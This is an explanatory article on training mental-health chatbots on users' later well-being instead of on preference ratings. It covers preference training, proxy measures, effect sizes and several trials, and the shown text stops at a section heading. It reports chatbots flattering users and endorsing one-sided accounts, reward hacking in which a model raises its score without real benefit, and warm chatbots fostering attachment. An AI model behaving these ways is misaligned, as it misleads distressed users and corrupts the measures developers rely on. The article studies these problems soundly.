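# Training Mental-Health Chatbots on Outcomes: Measuring Effects on Feelings, Behaviour and Families

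## What does it mean to train a mental-health chatbot on outcomes?

A mental-health chatbot is a computer program that people talk to about problems such as low mood, anxiety, loneliness, trouble at home and sometimes thoughts of suicide. Most now run on large language models, which generate text by predicting likely next words. Developers train these models further to make their replies useful and safe, which requires some measure of a good reply. Usually the measure is whether somebody who reads the reply says they like it. Training on outcomes instead uses evidence of how the person fared afterwards, such as whether a depressed user was less depressed a month later.

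Developers seldom have such evidence, because the company usually learns nothing more about a user's problem after the chat ends. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that companies should still offer at least one opt-in mode that they optimise for long-term well-being, because people now ask chatbots about relationships and hard decisions, where the answer they want often differs from the useful one.

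### Therapy chatbots and general assistants

Companies design and market some chatbots, such as Wysa and Woebot, specifically for mental health. Others, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general assistants that people use for everyday tasks and also for support. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of US adults, makes the same distinction but groups the companion app Replika with Woebot as a mental-health chatbot, so the distinction is not sharp.

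The difference between a therapy app and a general assistant affects how each can be trained. A therapy app's developer knows why people come, so it can ask them to fill in a depression questionnaire when they sign up and again six weeks later, and tune the whole product to the answers. In a general assistant, distress comes up among all kinds of other requests, often from people who do not think of the conversation as treatment and never agreed to a follow-up.

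Yet most people who use chatbots for their mental health use general-purpose ones. In a poll of 2,000 people for the charity Mental Health UK, 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health or well-being, and 66% of those had used general-purpose tools, according to The Independent's *Around one in three people have turned to AI for mental health*. Chatbots designed for therapeutic guidance and the benchmarks for judging them are still at an early stage, according to *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026).

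### How many people use them for support

Estimates of chatbot use for emotional support differ by more than a factor of ten. The most reliable figure for US adults comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 5,119 people from a nationally representative panel in February 2026. About half used chatbots. One in ten had used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five had used them for emotional support.

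Rates are mostly higher in surveys of young people. McBain and colleagues found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice by November 2025, up from 13.1% a year earlier in a survey with slightly different wording. Nearly two-thirds of these users had told nobody. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) reported a later survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, in which 34% had used chatbots for this purpose, 27% in the past month. However, *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) found a rate of only 2.7% among students in England.

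Much of the spread probably comes from differences in the questions. Okechukwu and colleagues counted use in the past year for "mental health support", which many teenagers would not call a chat about a bad day. McBain and colleagues asked about any use, ever, when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The UK's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,028 people and grouped companionship and social interaction with emotional support. One in three used AI for these purposes, according to eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025), but only 4% did so daily. Recruitment also affects the results. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* lists adult studies with results from 24% to 47%, several with only a few hundred participants.

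The gravest conversations are a tiny share of a very large total. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's estimates for users active in a given week:

| Possible sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | Number of people, at 800 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
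| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (abnormally raised mood and energy) | 0.07% | 560,000 |

The head counts are from Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. The attachment row uses OpenAI's measure of emotional reliance, which means attachment to a chatbot at the expense of other relationships, well-being or obligations. Some people show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count them more than once. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* gave a higher user count of more than 900 million a week but no new prevalence estimates.

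OpenAI warns that small changes in method can shift these numbers substantially. To see why, suppose that 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. For every million users, it flags 630 correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. More than half of the flags are wrong, even though the detector classifies nearly everyone correctly. A developer who used those flags to decide which replies to discourage would be training the chatbot mostly on false alarms.

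### How preference training works

A mother might write to a chatbot at night after a row with her teenage son. The model could send one of two replies. Reply A comforts her and agrees that he was in the wrong. Reply B comforts her too, then asks what led up to the row and suggests how she might talk to him tomorrow.

Which of these the model is more likely to send depends on post-training, the stage after its initial training on a large amount of text. The common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, works as follows.

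1. The developer has the model write two or more candidate replies to the same message.
2. A person compares the candidates and picks the better one. This person may be a paid rater, a clinician or the user.
3. The developer collects many thousands of such choices and fits a reward model to them. A reward model is a second model that takes a conversation and a reply and returns a single number, the reward, as a prediction of how much people would like that reply.
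4. The chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more probable. Engineers call the chatbot at this stage the policy, and this step the policy update.

The third step usually rests on a simple formula. If the reward model gives reply A the score *r*(A) and reply B the score *r*(B), then the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

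P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

A rater has a 50% chance of preferring A if the two replies score equally, and a 73% chance if A scores one point higher. So if raters choose A in 73 of 100 comparisons like this one, fitting the reward model puts A's score about one point above B's. In the fourth step, the algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the chatbot's starting behaviour. Without the penalty, the chatbot tends to produce odd text that happens to score well. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the chatbot directly from the comparisons, but they still train it on which reply somebody preferred.

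There is reason to expect Reply A to win tonight. Researchers at Stanford asked more than 1,000 volunteers to discuss real and hypothetical situations with chatbots, some of which the team had modified to be less agreeable. Platformer reports that people gave higher ratings to replies that endorsed their behaviour, trusted those chatbots more and were more inclined to return for advice. They also felt more justified in what they had done and were less willing to make up after an argument. This fault is usually called sycophancy, meaning agreement or endorsement that the facts do not justify. Reply A is sycophantic because the chatbot has heard only one side of the row and has no grounds for judging the son.

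B may do better next month because it gives the mother something to do. If she works out that the quarrel began with something she said at dinner, she may open the conversation differently the next day, and the quarrel may end there. After A, she goes to bed calmer but surer that she was right, which is unlikely to help when they talk in the morning.

None of this is certain. The Stanford volunteers reported how willing they were to make up, but that intention isn't enough to predict a month of family life. B may also backfire if a mother who already blames herself for everything hears the question about what led up to the row as an accusation and stops writing. We have to measure whether B works better than A, and for whom, because we can't learn that from tonight's rating.

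### What developers measure now, and what they train on

A training signal is any measurement that a developer uses to change a model's behaviour. The usual signals are comparisons by paid raters, thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, replies that experts write or grade (OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians for its 2025 update), and scores from automated graders that apply written rules. Anderson and colleagues add commercial pressure, since firms also watch retention and engagement when they shape a product. Retention is at least measured over weeks, but it counts visits, and a person who is doing better may well visit less.

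All of these are proxies, measures that are easy to collect and stand in for the outcome that matters. Satisfaction is the most tempting because there is so much data on it. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 91.7% of the young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot called the advice somewhat or very helpful. The researchers caution that this figure may reflect the chatbots' flattery more than the quality of their advice. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it was too flattering.

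Developers can use the same measure to evaluate a model or to train it, but the two uses carry different risks. Suppose a developer sends users a questionnaire a month after their conversations and evaluates a new version of the chatbot by comparing the answers with those collected under the old version. If the developer then uses the answers to make replies that preceded good answers more probable, the questionnaire becomes a training signal. An error in the questionnaire would mislead people reading the evaluation, but in training it would also affect the model, because optimisation reinforces whatever raises the score, even if the score is wrong. Engineers call this reward hacking when the measured reward rises but the thing it was meant to measure does not improve.

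In practice, developers often use the same measures to train a model and to evaluate it. OpenAI uses its written guides to sensitive conversations, which it calls taxonomies, both to teach the model and to track its performance. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, sampled one million conversations from March and April 2026 and ran an automatic classifier over those in which people sought personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships, according to results quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2026). Anthropic then made training data for relationship guidance, and later measured a sycophancy rate in Claude Opus 4.7 that was half that of Opus 4.6.

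This is probably good news for the mother, as she is now less likely to get reply A. But the rate only measures how often such replies occur, and it can fall whether families are getting on better, worse or just as before. When a developer uses the same classifier to choose training examples and to measure improvement, part of the gain may also come from the model fitting the classifier's quirks. A second measure that the developer keeps out of training guards against this. Anderson and colleagues sensibly propose following up days or weeks later with users who opt in, using their answers for evaluation first, and training on them only once somebody has shown that they are valid.

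### From a reply to a relationship

Between a reply and a better life at home lies a chain of events, and a developer can try to measure at any link.

| Link | In the mother's case | When it shows | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reaction | She rates the reply and says whether she feels calmer | Seconds to minutes | Relief at having written it all down |
| Later action | She talks to her son, or avoids him | A day to a week | She might have done so anyway |
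| Symptoms | Her score on a depression or anxiety questionnaire | Weeks | Sleep, work, medication, friends |
| Relationship | How she and her son get on, by both accounts | Weeks to months | All of the above, and everything in the son's life |

The first row is an immediate outcome, and the other three are delayed outcomes. Each outcome generally matters more than the one before it, because people use a chatbot for support in order to live better, and a pleasant five-minute chat is valuable mainly as a step towards that. A suicidal crisis is the main exception, because what happens in the next hour may be the outcome that matters most.

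Each link also appears more slowly and less often than the last. The mother can press a button after every reply, but she has only one relationship with her son, and by the time it has visibly changed she may have read several hundred replies. One link also doesn't guarantee the next. Anderson and colleagues cite an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily acted on a chatbot's personal advice, but their well-being did not improve.

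Training on outcomes raises two problems that are easy to confuse. Attribution means establishing that the chatbot caused the change. Credit assignment means dividing the reward for a whole conversation, or a month of conversations, among the individual replies. Anderson and colleagues illustrate credit assignment with a user who keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for several weeks can delay an honest look at the situation, even though no single reply was wrong and a rater judging replies one at a time would not have marked any down. When feedback on the real goal is this sparse, training drifts towards approval, which is a more plentiful signal.

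Critics of outcome training object that follow-ups are noisy, that few people complete them, and that collecting them invites surveillance. Anderson and colleagues grant most of this but reply that the alternative is to optimise for engagement and retention, which also shape people's lives and which nobody audits. This is a strong argument for measuring delayed outcomes but a weaker one for training on them, because a noisy measure does more damage when it is used as a training reward than when it is only used to check results.

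### What a trial is, and how to read its numbers

Asking people is not enough to establish what effect a chatbot had on them. In the Mental Health UK poll, one in five of those who had used AI for support said it helped them avoid a potential crisis, while 9% said a chatbot had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Both answers deserve attention, but they are claims about what would have happened without the chatbot, which nobody can observe in their own case.

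Comparing users with non-users does not show whether chatbots help or harm either. In the survey that HealthDay reported, young adults who had recently asked a chatbot for mental health advice were 2.2 times as likely as the others to have depression serious enough to concern a clinician. Chatbots may make people depressed, or depressed people may be more likely to use them. RTTNews (2026) similarly reported that, among students at the University of Bath, chatbot use was most common in those with very low well-being. The Bath researchers said their data could not show whether the chatbots helped or harmed.

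A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning each person at random either to use the chatbot or to join a control group that does not. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, both in age and income and in things nobody thought to measure, so a later difference between them is hard to attribute to anything except the chatbot.

The control group matters because distressed people often improve without help. They tend to seek support when they feel worst, and people selected for extreme scores usually score closer to the average next time, which statisticians call regression to the mean. What the control group gets also matters, because a chatbot that helps people more than being on a waiting list may not help them more than a good self-help book.

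Suppose 200 parents enter such a trial and fill in the PHQ-9, a short depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, where higher is worse. Both groups start at an average of 14. A month later, the chatbot group averages 10 and the control group 12. The chatbot group improved by four points and the control group by two without any chatbot, so the estimated effect of the chatbot is two points.

Whether two points is a lot depends on how much people differ anyway. The standard deviation expresses this as a typical distance from the average: take each person's distance from it, square the distances, average the squares and take the square root. When scores follow the familiar bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. Dividing the difference between the groups by the standard deviation gives a standardised effect size:

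*d* = (average of control group − average of chatbot group) / standard deviation

With a standard deviation of 5 points, *d* is (12 − 10) / 5, or 0.4. The subtraction is ordered so that a positive number means the chatbot group did better. Because *d* has no unit, readers can compare this result with one from a trial that used a different questionnaire. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. An effect of 0.4 means the average parent in the chatbot group ended up better off than about 66% of the control group, so the two groups still overlap heavily.

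Detecting small effects requires large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations at the usual threshold for statistical significance, researchers need roughly 100 people in each group. For an effect of 0.05, they need about 6,300. Weeks of conversations with a good chatbot might plausibly produce the larger effect. Choosing reply A over reply B on a single night would probably change the mother's depression score a month later by around 0.05 standard deviations or less.

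## How can a change in feeling be measured?

If the standard deviation on the PHQ-9 is 5 points, an effect size of 0.05 equals a quarter of a point. The PHQ-9 is scored in whole points, so an effect this small can't be detected from one person's answers. Some instruments can detect changes within minutes of a chatbot's reply, but they measure only passing moods.

### From minutes to months

| Instrument | What the person reports | Period it covers | Shortest useful interval |
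|---|---|---|---|
| Mood rating before and after a chat | How pleasant and how alert they feel | This moment | Minutes |
| Repeated prompts through the day | The same, several times a day | This moment | Hours, or about a week for a stable average |
| PHQ-9 and GAD-7 | How often symptoms of depression or anxiety bothered them | Past two weeks | Two weeks |
| WHO-5 | How much of the time they felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested | Past two weeks | Two weeks |
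| UCLA loneliness scales | How often they lack company or feel left out | No fixed period | Several weeks |
| Working-alliance scales | Whether they feel a bond and agree on goals and tasks | The work so far | A few sessions |

An affect grid is a quick way to record mood. It is a square that runs from unpleasant to pleasant along one side and from sleepy to alert along the other, and the person marks the spot that fits how they feel. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), people marked the grid immediately before and after conversations with a chatbot.

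A rise between the two marks is hard to interpret on its own, because the mother writes when she is most upset and would probably have been a little calmer ten minutes later anyway. The marks also don't show how long she stays calmer. To find out, researchers can prompt her by phone at, say, five random moments a day to rate how she feels right then. A week of answers gives an average that doesn't depend on her memory, and shows whether an improvement on Tuesday lasted until bedtime. But prompts are a nuisance, and people skip them. If they skip more on bad days, the average will make the week look better than it was.

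The PHQ-9 lists nine symptoms of depression, including low mood, poor sleep, tiredness and thoughts of being better off dead. The person rates how often each has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). By convention, symptoms count as mild from a total of 5, moderate from 10, moderately severe from 15 and severe from 20. The GAD-7 uses the same 0-to-3 scale for seven symptoms of anxiety. Some studies drop the PHQ-9's question about death and self-harm, which leaves the PHQ-8, scored from 0 to 24.

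The PHQ-9 asks about the past two weeks, so if the mother fills it in on Sunday and again on Wednesday, eleven of the fourteen days are the same. Even if Monday to Wednesday went wonderfully, an honest second answer would barely differ from the first. The two answers cover entirely different days only if they are at least two weeks apart, so a developer can't use this questionnaire to measure the effect of one evening's reply.

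The World Health Organization's WHO-5 also covers two weeks, but its five statements are all positive, so it can pick up improvement in people who had few symptoms to begin with. The UCLA loneliness scales have 20, 8 or 3 questions and ask people about their lives in general, so differences between answers given a few days apart mean little.

Working-alliance scales come from psychotherapy research, where clients rate their therapist after they have had time to form a view. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger (2026) collected these ratings after one week from people trying a Spring Health prototype. The average was just above the middle of the scale. The ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with how acceptable people found the app. This is very high, since 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, so the alliance scale may have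 measured little more than general approval of the chatbot. Graupensperger also warns against judging alliance with a chatbot by the benchmarks for human therapists.

### Emotion inferred from text

All these scales rely on people answering questions. A developer could instead look for signs of feeling in the conversations it already has on record, which requires no effort from users and covers all of them.

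Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, built 25 automatic classifiers. Each is a question about a conversation, which a language model answers with yes, no or unsure. Five of the questions are broad, covering loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. The other twenty are narrower, such as whether the user is seeking support or whether the chatbot used a pet name. To save computing, the system runs a narrow question only if the answer to a related broad one was yes. The team, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, ran about 36 million classifications over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without any human reading them.

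In its basic form, the method marks a whole conversation as positive if any one message in it is positive. Phang and colleagues point out that this makes false positives more likely in long conversations. A classifier that wrongly flags one message in a hundred would wrongly flag about 10% of conversations with ten messages, but 63% of those with a hundred. Heavy users who have long chats would then look more emotional than light users even if both wrote in the same way. The team ran a separate analysis to adjust for this, and in the main study of ChatGPT use they had the model judge each conversation as a whole.

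OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) compared its classifiers with self-report by surveying ChatGPT users, and received 4,076 responses. The classifier results correlated with the survey answers. For instance, a small group of heavy voice users had a large share of emotionally expressive conversations, and they were also more likely to agree that they considered ChatGPT a friend. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real. But the survey mainly asked whether people saw ChatGPT as a tool or a companion, and respondents chose to take part, so the agreement doesn't show that the classifiers can detect whether somebody is getting better.

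*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. They were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. In the conversations, both the people and the chatbot behaved differently across these conditions, but the conditions had no significant effect on self-reported loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. A developer who read only the conversations could have inferred an effect on well-being that the questionnaires did not show. The differences in the conversations may not matter for well-being, or 981 people may have been too few to detect a small effect.

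The first summary of this trial, which OpenAI and MIT published in March 2025, was less cautious. It linked brief use of voice to better well-being and personal conversations to more loneliness. The one firm pattern in the revised paper is that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition. Since participants chose how much to use it, lonelier people may simply have talked to it longer.

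The two studies also found opposite differences between voice and text. On the ordinary ChatGPT platform, most classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text ones. In the trial, text users' messages showed more emotion on average. Part of the discrepancy may arise because one study counted conversations and the other counted messages. But people who choose voice mode probably also differ from people assigned to it, and no classifier can correct for that.

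### How far must one person's score move?

Suppose the mother's PHQ-9 score falls from 14 to 10 in a month. Some of the drop may be measurement error, because she would not give the same answers twice even if nothing had changed. The reliability of a questionnaire is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people. If the scores have a standard deviation of 5 and a reliability of 0.84, we can calculate in three steps whether the drop is larger than measurement error alone would probably produce.

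1. The typical error in one score is 5 × √(1 − 0.84) = 5 × 0.4 = 2 points.
2. A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so the typical error in a change is 2 × √2 = 2.83 points.
3. If only error is at work, 95% of changes will be smaller than 1.96 × 2.83 = 5.5 points.

Psychologists call a change larger than this a reliable change. Scores are whole numbers, so the mother's score would have to fall by at least six points, to 8 or lower, but it fell by only four.

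A change below the threshold may still be real. A person who has truly improved by four points will cross the threshold only about three times in ten. The test guards against false claims about individuals but misses many real improvements. Averages are far more precise because the errors in different people's scores mostly cancel out. In a group of 100, the typical error in the average change is 2.83 / √100, or about 0.3 points. A developer can therefore be confident that a group has improved by an average of four points but still be unsure about nearly everyone in it. Neither calculation shows what caused the change.

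### Why the worst scores improve most

Measurement error and ordinary ups and downs in mood also produce regression to the mean, and its size can be calculated. If a developer enrols people who score 15 on the PHQ-9 from a population that averages 8, some of them usually score 15, some usually score 12 but have had a bad fortnight, and some usually score 18 but have had a good one. More people in the population usually score 12 than 18, because 12 is nearer the average, so the group includes more people who have had a bad fortnight than a good one. At the next test, bad fortnights no longer outnumber good ones, and the group's average falls.

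The size of the fall depends on the retest correlation, which is the correlation between people's first and second scores. If it is 0.84, the expected second score is

8 + 0.84 × (15 − 8) = 13.9

The group improves by 1.1 points without any treatment. People who start at 20 will average 18.1 on the second test, an improvement of 1.9. Regression to the mean therefore makes whatever happened between the two tests appear to have worked best for the people with the worst initial scores.

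Graupensperger's pilot found this pattern. In the autumn of 2025, 125 American adults with at least mild anxiety or depression were enrolled and asked to use the chatbot for an hour a week for two weeks. There was no control group. Depression on the PHQ-8 and anxiety on the GAD-7 each fell by 1.3 points, or about 0.32 standard deviations. Well-being on the WHO-5 rose slightly, and loneliness did not change significantly. In a further analysis, people with worse scores at the start improved more. The next table converts that analysis's predictions for depression into points, using the standard deviation of 4.1 among the people included, and compares them with what regression to the mean would produce in a population averaging 8.

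| PHQ-8 score at the start | Fall predicted from the pilot | Fall from regression alone, retest correlation 0.84 | Fall from regression alone, retest correlation 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 12.5 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| 17.5 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 4.3 |

Regression to the mean explains about a third of the predicted fall at 15 if the retest correlation is 0.84, and nearly all of it if the correlation is 0.55. The correlation for these people over two weeks is unknown, but 0.55 would be low for a depression questionnaire, so regression probably doesn't explain all of the fall in depression. It could explain all of the fall in anxiety, because a population average of 5.6 and a retest correlation of 0.73 would reproduce the pilot's entire anxiety curve, and neither value looks unusual.

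Two features of the study add to the problem. The depression analysis included only people who scored at least 5 at the start, which left out low scorers, whose scores would tend to drift upwards. Participants could also earn up to $275, much of it for time spent in the app, and may have answered generously about a product they were being paid to try.

Graupensperger lists regression to the mean as a limitation, but adds that the improvements, especially among people with severe symptoms, look larger than those in studies of people on a waiting list. That comparison is fair only if the people on waiting lists started with equally high scores, because regression to the mean is also larger when symptoms are more severe. The pilot needed a control group with the same starting scores, and the researchers, who worked for Spring Health and held shares in it, call for randomised trials.

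### Does liking a conversation predict benefit?

The pilot offers weak support for the idea that people who like a conversation get better, which would have to be reliably true for ratings to replace questionnaires. People who at first found the chatbot's replies personalised improved somewhat more than others who had started with similar symptoms, but the correlation was 0.29, which accounts for only about 8% of the variation in improvement (0.29 squared). Feeling understood and finding the chatbot professional had slightly weaker links with improvement. First impressions of trust, emotional safety and feeling heard had no significant link with it. Feeling heard was associated with a higher working alliance a week into the study, so a developer who looked only at the alliance score would have concluded that validating people's feelings was what worked.

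Larger experiments are less encouraging. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial there in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. According to the university, the chatbot had expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a rater comparing transcripts might well have preferred the chatbot.

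Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of a large sample of adults in France to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*). The AI group ended up lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group. Osmonbekov (2026), who gives the sample as 12,365, reports that they had nonetheless rated the conversations as enjoyable (*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*). One reason for caution is that a daily instruction to talk about personal matters may make anybody dwell on their loneliness. But the AI group also ate more meals alone and saw less of friends and family, which is harder to explain that way.

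### Four weeks with a warmer or cooler chatbot

Unlike these studies, one by Kirk and colleagues varied how likeable the chatbot itself was. It tracked both how much people liked the chatbot and their well-being over a month. In the study, 2,028 British adults had a 5-to-10-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single session and filled in a follow-up survey about a month later.

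The team controlled the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers. The steering vector is another such list, which the researchers trained on thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one cool, to shift the model between the two manners. They added it to the numbers in one layer of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Adding the whole vector made the chatbot friendly and eager for a relationship, and it joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about itself. Subtracting the vector made the chatbot formal and distant. The trial used five settings, from −1 (coolest) to +1 (warmest). Unlike a written instruction to be warm, the vector still worked when a user told the chatbot to behave differently. In separate tests, warmer settings also produced more sycophantic replies, so the trial's results concern warmth and flattery together.

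The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier chats. People rated each conversation from 0 to 100. At the first session, they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people tired of the warm versions and partly because they came to like the cool ones more. They never found the warm versions more helpful. The warm versions left people feeling slightly better after a chat, by about 2.5 points on average, but this benefit also shrank over the month.

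Attachment, by contrast, increased over the month. Each Friday, people rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which the researchers call separation distress. It was 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it rose in all groups, but faster with the warm ones. People also felt increasingly less understood by the chatbot. In 23% of participants, liking fell while separation distress rose, which the researchers regard as an early sign of dependency. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cool one, and one for every 11 people who discuss emotional matters with a warm chatbot instead of politics with a cool one.

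Attachment peaked at the +0.5 warmth setting, and the warmest chatbot put people off. The team rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for the same behaviour, and the typical 2025 model scored about +0.3, fairly close to the peak.

At the start and end of the month, people also completed short scales for depression and anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact. The researchers combined these into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Warmth made no discernible difference to either. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations, so any benefit or harm from a warmer manner must be very small on average. People who spent the month on emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who argued about politics.

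The trial is strong evidence about warmth but weaker evidence about chatbots in general, partly because it had no group without AI. Among people who discussed emotional matters, the researchers found no difference in emotional health between daily users and those who had only one session, but they had not randomly assigned people between the two studies. The participants came from the general population, most had little depression to begin with, and four weeks of short, paid conversations may be too little to help or harm them. People who are severely depressed or isolated could respond differently. So could users of chatbots built for therapy, which Llama was not. Randomised trials have tested several chatbots of that kind.

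The evidence on attachment is also limited, because separation distress was measured with a single question and rose mainly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot. Some of the rise may have been ordinary regret that a pleasant, paid study was ending. However, people who had used warm chatbots daily also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single session with a warm chatbot had no such effect a month later.

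Developers usually collect preferences after a single exchange, which is when the warm versions had their largest advantage. A developer choosing by ratings would still have picked a warm version after a month, because the same people still found the warm versions more engaging at the twentieth session. Only the questionnaires would have shown that the warm versions did people no more good than the others.

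## How can a change in behaviour be measured?

After a month, the mother may feel no less depressed but have changed what she does, for example by apologising to her son or booking an appointment with her doctor. Other people and machines can sometimes observe an action, unlike a feeling. But the same action can have different causes, so a higher number on most behavioural measures may be a good or a bad sign.

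| Measure | Source | Typical error | Is more better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported follow-through | The user says later whether she took the advice | She forgets, wants to please, or counts what she would have done anyway | Only if the advice was good |
| Completed exercises | The app logs each finished lesson or worksheet | She taps through without doing the work, or does it on paper | Usually, if the exercises suit her problem |
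| Appointments and referrals | Health-service records | The records omit care elsewhere and the reason for a visit | Often for first visits, but later ones may mean slow recovery |
| Phone and wearable data | Sensors for movement, sleep and location | She leaves the device at home, or one reading fits several explanations | It depends on what is normal for her |
| Use of the chatbot | The company's own logs | An idle screen counts as use | Unclear, since heavy use may mean benefit, dependence or worsening |

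### Do people follow a chatbot's advice?

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the UK. Each person chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about it, such as whether they often had difficulty sleeping. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models.

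In eight of the versions, people discussed a personal problem. These eight covered every combination of three choices: whether GPT-4o had detailed safety instructions, whether it had instructions to give specific, practical advice, and whether it could see the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth version, the control, people talked about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

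In the eight advice groups, 75.6% said they had, compared with 59.5% in the control group. Access to personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, but this effect is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 8 percentage points. The other two choices made no detectable difference. A trial needs about 1,700 people on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference, and this one had roughly 1,000.

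Three in five people who chatted about a hobby gave the same answer, so the 75.6% alone does not show that the chatbot changed what three in four users did. Some of the hobby group really had followed advice, because GPT-4o made suggestions about hobbies too, about four for every ten exchanges. Others may have counted things they were going to do anyway, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

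The 16-point gap is therefore a better estimate of the chatbot's influence than the 75.6%, but it is still inexact because the two groups were reporting on different advice. A suggestion about a hobby may be easier to follow than one about a difficult boss.

Developers could get a cleaner comparison by asking people whether they took a particular action, rather than whether they followed the chatbot's advice. They could ask every mother in a trial, including those who had no chatbot, whether she had talked to her son about the row in the past week. The difference between the groups would estimate how many of those talks the chatbot caused. This works well for a therapy app that recommends the same few steps to everybody. It is harder for a general assistant, because each user gets different advice and the researchers can't list the actions beforehand.

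### What happened to their well-being

Luettgau and colleagues also combined questionnaires, including ones on mood, depression, anxiety and sleep, into one well-being score. Straight after the conversation, people who had received personal advice scored lower, relative to where they had started, than people who had talked about a hobby. The difference was small, at roughly 0.09 standard deviations, and the hobby chat was not a neutral comparison because it gave people a brief lift. By the follow-up, the gap had shrunk to 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

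If a developer had used the first of these scores as the reward, training would have penalised advice for a difference that vanished within three weeks, and pushed the model towards small talk. In the mother's case, it might have penalised reply B simply because thinking about the row is less pleasant than thinking about something else. A reward based on the follow-up would not have penalised advice, but it would not have favoured it either, because the two groups' scores were level by then.

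Personalised advice left people slightly better off at follow-up than unpersonalised advice, by 0.05, but no better off than the hobby chat. The averages do not seem to mask harm to a subgroup. On two-question screens for depression and anxiety, about 6 to 8% of people got noticeably worse between the first session and the follow-up, at similar rates in every group. Without the control group, a developer could have blamed the advice for these cases.

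People who said they had followed the advice gained more than those who had not, by 0.11 at follow-up. A gap of 0.05 had already appeared straight after the conversation, before anybody had time to act, so the difference at follow-up is not good evidence that acting on the advice helped. In the hobby group, the gap was 0.13 straight after the conversation and 0.17 at follow-up. People who were already hopeful or ready to change probably both followed more advice and felt better for other reasons.

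These results concern one short conversation, mostly about fairly ordinary problems. They can't show what months of advice would do, or how people in a crisis would respond.

### When is following advice a good outcome?

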